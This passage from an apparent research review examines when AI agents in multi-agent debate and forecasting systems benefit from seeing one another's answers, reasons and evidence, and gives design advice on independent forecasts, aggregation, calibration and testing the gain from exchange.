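Of those 960 switches, 349 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Among wrong agents that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right.

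When at least one peer was right, seeing peers' answers helped more often than it hurt. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers had shared the agent's first answer, about 33% of wrong agents adopted the right answer and about 24% of right agents adopted a wrong one. When agents also saw their peers' reasons, the figures were 40% and 32%. This is the best evidence that agents don't follow one another blindly, though it comes from one model. In seven other combinations of model and benchmark, helpful switches were at least as common as harmful ones, but the differences could have been due to chance.

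The exchange still did not make the group more accurate. Compared with reconsidering alone, seeing other agents' answers and reasons corrected the group's verdict on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. One reason is that an agent can become more accurate by joining the majority without changing the outcome of a vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič's earlier experiment with numerical estimates had a similar result.

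How often a model changes its answers when asked again varies widely with the model and the wording of the prompt. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On another benchmark, asking GPT-4o to reconsider changed about twice as many answers as asking it to answer again. A control run with one model or prompt therefore can't be used for another.

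Wynn and colleagues had no such control. When an agent drops an answer that nobody else gave, it may be yielding to pressure, or the answer may have been a lucky guess that it wouldn't have repeated. Bertalanič and Fortuna used the control to compare accuracy, but reported abandonment and repair rates only for discussion. The 28-point gap between Ministral's two scores on the maths problems shows that its peers' responses did harm. Its agents abandoned 70% of their right answers, but some of those answers would probably have changed without seeing those responses.

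### Answers, confidence and reasons

An agent that sees only its peers' answers can do little more than count them. Hao and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o four constructed peer answers to each question. It answered 5.6% of the questions correctly when none of the peer answers was right, 14.0% when one was right and the other three gave the same wrong option, 61.2% when two were right, and 89.2% when three were right. Choosing the most common answer is sensible when the peers' errors are independent, but four copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

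Agents could use their peers' stated confidence to decide how much weight to give each answer, provided that confident agents are right more often. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, agents stated their confidence from 0 to 100 and saw their peers' answers listed from most to least confident. All the models were extremely overconfident, and discussion made their confidence a worse guide to accuracy. The agents mostly followed the majority, but they were also somewhat influenced by the peer at the top of the list. Since that peer was always the most confident, the experiment can't separate the effect of confidence from that of position.

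Agents find reasons more persuasive than answers alone, whether or not the reasons are sound. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, 487 agents kept their answers both when they reconsidered alone and when they saw only their peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer when they also saw the reasons. Of these, 146 switched from a wrong answer to the right one, 166 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

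Hao and colleagues then tested whether agents would adopt a peer's wrong answer. They assigned each agent the correct option as its earlier answer, regardless of what it had actually answered, and showed it a peer who preferred a wrong option. The table shows how often agents switched to the wrong option for each kind of support the peer offered.

| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
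|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that didn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates are far higher than in ordinary debate because Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed likely to give in, so comparing the rates within each column is more informative. GPT-4o followed its peer more often when the peer added text of almost any kind, while DeepSeek's model became less willing to follow a peer whose text didn't address the question. But a plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive for all three models.

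Reasons should help most when the listener can check them. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a debate about which entries in a table of data were errors. A critic used the table to check each entry that another agent had flagged, then made that agent revise. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding errors and avoiding false alarms, the debate scored 0.47, one agent 0.19, and a vote among five samples 0.18. The debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote, but taking five samples instead of one had not raised the score. The first ChatGPT copy in the gems problem could also check what it was told, by redoing the arithmetic.

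Newer models may give in less often. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees discuss 50 political and social questions, using three GPT-5.6 models and the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much the agents said they agreed, but their final answers matched their first ones 92% to 97% of the time. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether keeping first answers makes a group more accurate. It does suggest that the rates at which small, older models abandon their answers may not apply to current ones.

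### When each agent holds different facts

In all the tests above, agents had the same question and the same information. Discussion should help most when each agent knows something the others don't. In 1985 the psychologists Stasser and Titus designed a test of this kind for people, known as a hidden profile. Facts given to every member of a group favour a wrong option, and facts scattered among the members show which option is right.

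Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench. In one, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and is reached by a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and is reached by a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others lack:

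- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill still has a driveway, so it's the right choice. But no single fact does much to rule out a route, so the four facts are complements, like the two coins. The agents could keep announcing their preferred towns forever without getting closer to the answer.

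Across 15 models, groups that discussed such tasks chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion. Some models with strong individual scores, including versions of GPT-5, gained little from discussion. Larger groups also gained less: discussion raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, although the tasks differed by group size.

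Human groups also fail to combine everything their members know, but less severely. On three of the tasks, human groups' accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, while GPT-4.1 groups' accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%. When given all the facts, people were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4.1. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap between initial and full-information accuracy for human groups, but only about 31% for GPT-4.1 groups.

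Li, Naito and Shirado then tested whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. On 18 tasks, they made every agent reveal all its information in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. So the agents could combine the facts easily once they had them. Galanis's market experiment lacked a test like this, and the result supports the explanation that his traders failed mostly because they didn't disclose enough. But HiddenBench's agents didn't share even though they weren't competing for money and so had no motive for secrecy.

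Other studies also find that AI agents often don't share what only they know. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares human and AI groups choosing which cards to turn over in a logic puzzle. When only one member had picked a certain card, human groups almost always heard about it early on, while in AI groups the other members often never heard about it.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied nine models and compared what agents said in the group with what they answered in private. They explain the difference with a simple model. When an agent's private answer differs from the majority it sees, it goes along with the majority in public with probability *c*. If it does so, it also adopts the majority's answer in private with probability *a*. Openly stated disagreement makes agents reconsider, and *γ* is the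 net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the small share of right agents is multiplied in each round by

**1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ***

The correct minority therefore grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. If agents hide their disagreement half the time, the minority grows by 5% a round and can eventually win. If they hide it 60% of the time, the minority shrinks by 6% a round.

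As the model predicts, discussion helped less the further a team was above its threshold, in Mansuri and colleagues' own hidden-profile task and in two of three other benchmarks. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced how often they hid disagreement, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. But the model underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when decisive facts reached the group, and the model tracks only whether answers are right or wrong, not how facts spread.

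Models that reason at length before answering were worse at sharing information. They mentioned facts that supported their own choice and left out those that supported other choices. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, shared the decisive facts more often and gained more from discussion, even though it used those facts less well. Switching off extended reasoning also increased the gain from discussion, mainly because agents were then less likely to privately adopt the majority's answer.

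Asking agents to share information helps, but the exact instructions matter a lot. On three HiddenBench tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%. Adding one agent told to dissent raised it to 49.2%, but the same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Agents did better when they followed a fixed sequence. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two facts relevant to the decision and give a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%.

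These gains are probably larger than a typical group could expect. In HiddenBench, the facts that all agents share always favour a wrong option. For most of the benchmark, Li, Naito and Shirado also kept only tasks that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided. Evidence about real questions is rarely divided in such a misleading way. When Mansuri and colleagues divided the evidence for medical diagnoses and multi-step research questions, discussion helped only a little.

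## When should an AI advisory system let its agents see one another's forecasts?

The agents in HiddenBench chose well once the researchers made them state their facts before the discussion. Anyone who builds an AI advisory system can likewise control how its agents share information. There is a good case for letting agents see one another's work when they hold different evidence, but a poor one when they are copies of one model that have read the same pages. Most systems fall between these two cases, so the details of the exchange matter.

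### Record independent forecasts first

Each agent should finish its own research and record a forecast before it sees anyone else's. This protects the first forecasts from anchoring and herding, and it keeps agents from cutting their research short because they have already seen an answer. If sharing makes the forecasts worse, the system can still use the originals. Experiments with people and with AI support this approach. On Estimize, the average forecast was usually more accurate when users hadn't seen the others' forecasts, and *POIROT*'s AI teams reached worse verdicts on the trading benchmark after reading one another's assessments.

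Some forecasting platforms hide the crowd's forecast for similar reasons. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that the site hides it for a while after a question opens, because the first few predictions might otherwise bias later ones. This protects only early forecasters, since anyone who arrives after the hidden period sees the crowd's forecast before making their own. Estimize's stricter rule also covers people who arrive late.

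Structured protocols for expert panels follow the same order. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert researches a question and gives a private estimate with a range. The experts then see the group's estimates, discuss them, and give a second private estimate. A formula combines the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, then revise their estimates after seeing and discussing one another's. Most of the improvement came from averaging. The typical person's first estimates had an error score of .042, and the typical group's average scored .032. After the discussion, the groups' score fell to .027, with six groups improving and two getting slightly worse. No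 group revised without seeing its members' estimates, so some of that second gain may have come from thinking again.

An AI agent's first forecast may not be independent even if the agent hasn't seen the other agents' forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model with a search tool can find a prediction market's price and copy it. If three agents all find the same price, they have already seen a shared forecast. A designer can block forecasting sites during the first stage and add the market price later, as a separate input with its own weight.

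### Reveal everything at once

The system should then show every agent the others' work at the same time. If agents forecast one after another, the first ones get too much weight, especially if later ones double-count their evidence. This argument is theoretical, but the experiments with people fit it. The AI evidence is indirect. Hashemi and colleagues' agents chose songs one after another, and many copied heavily, but the researchers didn't test a version in which all the agents chose, saw one another's choices and then revised together.

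Agents can also end up announcing their forecasts in sequence by accident. If they post to a shared thread as they finish, the fastest one posts first, and it may be fastest because it searched least. The system can avoid this by holding every forecast until the last agent finishes or a deadline passes.

### Share documents before numbers

Li and colleagues, whose agents corrected one another about Trump and Putin, also tested what agents should exchange. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 250 Polymarket questions, with up to 20 documents per question. In the full system, all three read the half of the documents that best matched the question, and each read its own share of the rest.

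| What the agents read | What they exchanged | Brier score of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Partly different documents (the full system) | Arguments and cited documents | .1647 |
| Partly different documents | Probabilities only | .1687 |
| Partly different documents | Nothing | .1698 |
| The same documents | Arguments and cited documents | .1649 |
| The same documents | Arguments and probabilities | .1815 |
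| None: always forecast the overall share of yes answers, 23.2% | – | .1782 |

Li and colleagues conclude that dividing the evidence drives the improvement. Their results make this doubtful, because the agents that scored .1815 had identical documents and also saw one another's probabilities. When the researchers withheld only the probabilities, agents with identical documents did as well as the full system. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents helped (.2212 compared with .2426), so it is probably worth both dividing the documents and withholding the probabilities.

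The exchange itself added little. Agents with different documents scored .1698 without any contact and .1647 after sharing arguments, and 250 questions are too few to tell that difference from chance. Sharing probabilities did no visible harm to these agents either. It seems to be harmful mainly when all the agents have read the same documents, since they then have no evidence of their own to keep them from moving toward one another's forecasts. In that case, disagreement fell by about three quarters after one exchange.

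The system should give agents source documents and the claims that rest on them, and send probabilities only to the aggregator. This guards against anchoring and the false consensus that complementary facts can produce. HiddenBench's results also favor this approach, so it has better support from AI experiments than the alternatives. Documents also let agents check arguments that are plausible but wrong.

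### Summaries and rounds

If agents see forecasts, the designer has to choose between showing them each agent's number and showing a summary such as the average. An anonymous summary prevents deference to one agent but leaves out information. The iterated poll that did well in Healy and colleagues' experiment showed students only the group's average. Schneider and Schramm showed agents every forecast, and *Scalable Delphi* gave them a summary, but neither compared the two, so this choice rests on theory and experiments with people.

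A compromise is to show every agent's reasons separately, in random order and without the model's name or stated confidence. A single summary could easily drop a fact that only one agent mentioned, and the group may need that fact.

One exchange of forecasts is a sensible default. The third round in Li and colleagues' study brought a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and accuracy fell over successive rounds in several debate experiments. More rounds help perfect reasoners who have to infer one another's evidence from their forecasts, but agents that can read one another's documents don't need to do that. Stopping the exchange as soon as the agents agree is a bad idea, since they may agree only because nobody has mentioned the decisive fact.

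### Combining the forecasts

The median limits the influence of a lone outlier, whether that agent misread the question and forecast 99% or is the only one that is right. In the Putin case, where only one of the three agents was right at first, the median of the independent forecasts had a worse Brier score than the average, .94 against .43. With three agents and divided evidence, the average is the safer choice, because a lone dissenter may have read something the others haven't. With a dozen copies that have all read the same pages, an outlier is more likely to be a mistake.

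Both rules can produce forecasts too close to 50% when the agents have separate evidence, as with the three agents whose separate clues justified 89% rather than 67%. Reaching 89% requires multiplying the log-odds by three. The right multiplier is one if the agents share all their evidence and between one and three if they share some of it, but nobody can work it out from the forecasts alone.

The push should also move the average forecast away from the base rate, which may not be 50%. Suppose events of some kind happen 23% of the time, and three agents each have an independent clue that doubles the odds. Each agent forecasts 37.5%, but the three clues together justify 71%. Pushing the average away from 50% would lower it, to 29% if the log-odds are multiplied by √3.

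Forecasting researchers have used that multiplier, which turns a 70% forecast into 81%. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* applied it to the average of several GPT-5.1 forecasts, the Brier score worsened from .1517 to .1542, as one would expect from copies with much the same information. According to *AIA Forecaster*, such corrections help only when the original forecast is on the right side of 50%.

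Li and colleagues went the other way and pulled their averages towards 30%. They halved the gap between 30% and any higher average, and cut the gap for lower averages by a fifth, so 80% became 55% and 10% became 14%. The full system's Brier score improved from .1647 to .1575. They had chosen these values on the same questions, but the values also improved the score on the second set, from .2212 to .2006. On the Polymarket questions, applying the correction to agents that never communicated improved their score (.1698 to .1596) by more than exchanging arguments did. The correction helps models that overestimate how often things happen, but would hurt accuracy on questions where most answers are yes.

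A designer who knows the agents' track records can also weight their votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if the agents' errors are independent and each one votes yes or no, the best weight is the log-odds of being right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the agent's probability of being right. An agent that is right 80% of the time then outvotes three that are right 60% of the time. Because models' errors are rarely independent, the paper also tries a rule that drops this assumption and counts how often each answer was correct for every pattern of votes. Three agents have only eight possible patterns, but ten have 1,024, so estimating the counts for ten agents takes many resolved questions.

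These weights have to come from past accuracy. Hemming and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted which participants would be accurate, and language models' stated confidence is also a poor predictor of accuracy.

Recalibrating one model is usually no substitute for adding a second. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) recalibrated weaker AI forecasters individually and compared the best one with the best pair. The single forecaster matched or beat the pair in only two of 16 groups of comparisons. The researchers picked both winners by their scores on the test questions, which somewhat favors the pairs if there were more of them to choose from.

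### The person at the end

A person who combines advice from several agents may count their shared evidence twice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people make forecasts about city services, see recommendations and then forecast again. When people saw recommendations from two AIs, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. With this weighting, if both AIs are 30 points too high, their error raises the person's final forecast by about 20 points.

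In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made decisions with advice from panels of AIs. Unanimous panels put strong pressure on them to conform and led them to rely too much on the AI, while a minority opinion on the panel reduced both effects. Letting agents exchange views tends to make them unanimous, even when it doesn't make them more accurate. The system should therefore show the person the spread of the independent forecasts, the combined forecast, and the main reason for dissent. It would also help to state the effective number of forecasters, so that people don't mistake nine similar models for nine independent opinions.

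People should also commit to a view before they see the advice, for the same reason that agents should. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzed an experiment on this and found that deciding first can improve how people use AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them recognize when the AI is better than they are.

AI advice can still be very useful to forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people one of three chatbots while they forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, one told to forecast carefully and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third was an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with either GPT-4 Turbo assistant had errors 24% to 28% smaller than people with the weaker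 model, and the assistant told to be overconfident helped about as much as the careful one.

That is odd, because the badly instructed assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions, and its forecast on migrants was more than five times the true figure. People evidently didn't just copy it. They may have gained from discussing the question with a capable model, but the experiment didn't isolate the reason. The ranking is fragile with only six questions, since leaving out the one about Bitcoin put the good assistant ahead, by 41% to 29%. The researchers also tested whether AI help made the crowd's forecasts too alike to average well, and found no consistent sign that it did.

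In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro looked for that problem outside the laboratory. After finding that three AI models share most of their errors, Spiro tested whether human crowds had picked those errors up, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro later forecast, with a correlation of .20. But that could happen because people and models both tend to end up nearer the truth. After Spiro controlled for this, a crowd that started ten points away from the models moved only 0.23 points towards them, with a margin of error from −0.27 to 0.73 points.

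Spiro warns that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and suggests that about 500 questions would be enough. The study's own figures imply closer to 1,300, since its 179 questions could reliably detect only an effect almost three times as large. The timing is a bigger weakness. Spiro measured the later forecasts from February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch and before any of the three models existed, so forecasters could at most have copied the models' much weaker predecessors. The crowd also had little reason to defer to the models, because it was far more accurate on these questions (a Brier score of .084, against .161 for the best model). In late 2026, forecasters have access to stronger models, and the crowd no longer has such a large lead in accuracy.

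Spiro also compared which topics people and models get wrong. Across five topics, the two patterns had a correlation of .87 before ChatGPT and −.28 afterwards. Spiro takes the first figure as a sign that models learned their biases from people, which is plausible. But with only five topics, some with fewer than ten later questions, the change could easily be chance. People and models were also forecasting many of the same events, so a run of surprising outcomes in technology would make both look biased in the same direction.

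### Testing the exchange on resolved questions

Since the published gains from exchange are small and depend on the models, a designer should measure the gain in the system at hand. The test is simple if the system keeps its independent forecasts. For each resolved question, combine the agents' first forecasts and score the result, then do the same with their revised forecasts, using the same rule. The average difference between the two scores is the gain, and its standard deviation across questions determines how many questions the test needs:

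**questions needed ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²**

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table applies the formula to Schneider and Schramm's groups of three different models.

| Notes and score | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
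|---|---|---|---|
| Shared notes, log loss | .020 | .117 | 270 |
| Divided notes, log loss | .022 | .237 | 910 |
| Shared notes, Brier score | .009 | .051 | 250 |
| Divided notes, Brier score | .008 | .102 | 1,280 |
| Shared notes, log loss, if the true gain is half as large | .010 | .117 | 1,080 |

Measuring the gain takes more than three times as many questions when evidence is divided among the agents, because they start further apart and move further, so the gain varies more from one question to the next. Unfortunately, this is also where exchanging forecasts should help most.

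Halving the gain in the last row is prudent because the measured gain may be an overestimate. With 202 questions and a standard deviation of .117, a measured gain must exceed about .016 to be significant. If the true gain were .010, any significant measured gain would overstate it by at least 60%.

The models shouldn't already be able to know the answers to the questions. An agent that remembers the outcome has nothing to learn from its peers, so such questions dilute the measured gain. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95% sure, which caught 27% of the 568 questions. But that filter also removes questions that were just easy. It's better to use questions that resolved after every model's training ended, with a search tool that returns only pages from before the forecast date. Related questions also provide less information than the same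 number of independent ones, so ten about one election may be worth only two or three.

The test also needs the control that Fortuna and Bertalanič used, a second group of agents that revises alone. The designer should then compare the two groups' revised forecasts. The difference between them has its own standard deviation, which the designer should estimate from a pilot before deciding how many questions to collect. If the exchange shows no gain over revising alone, the designer can drop it and save the computation needed for every agent to read the others' work.
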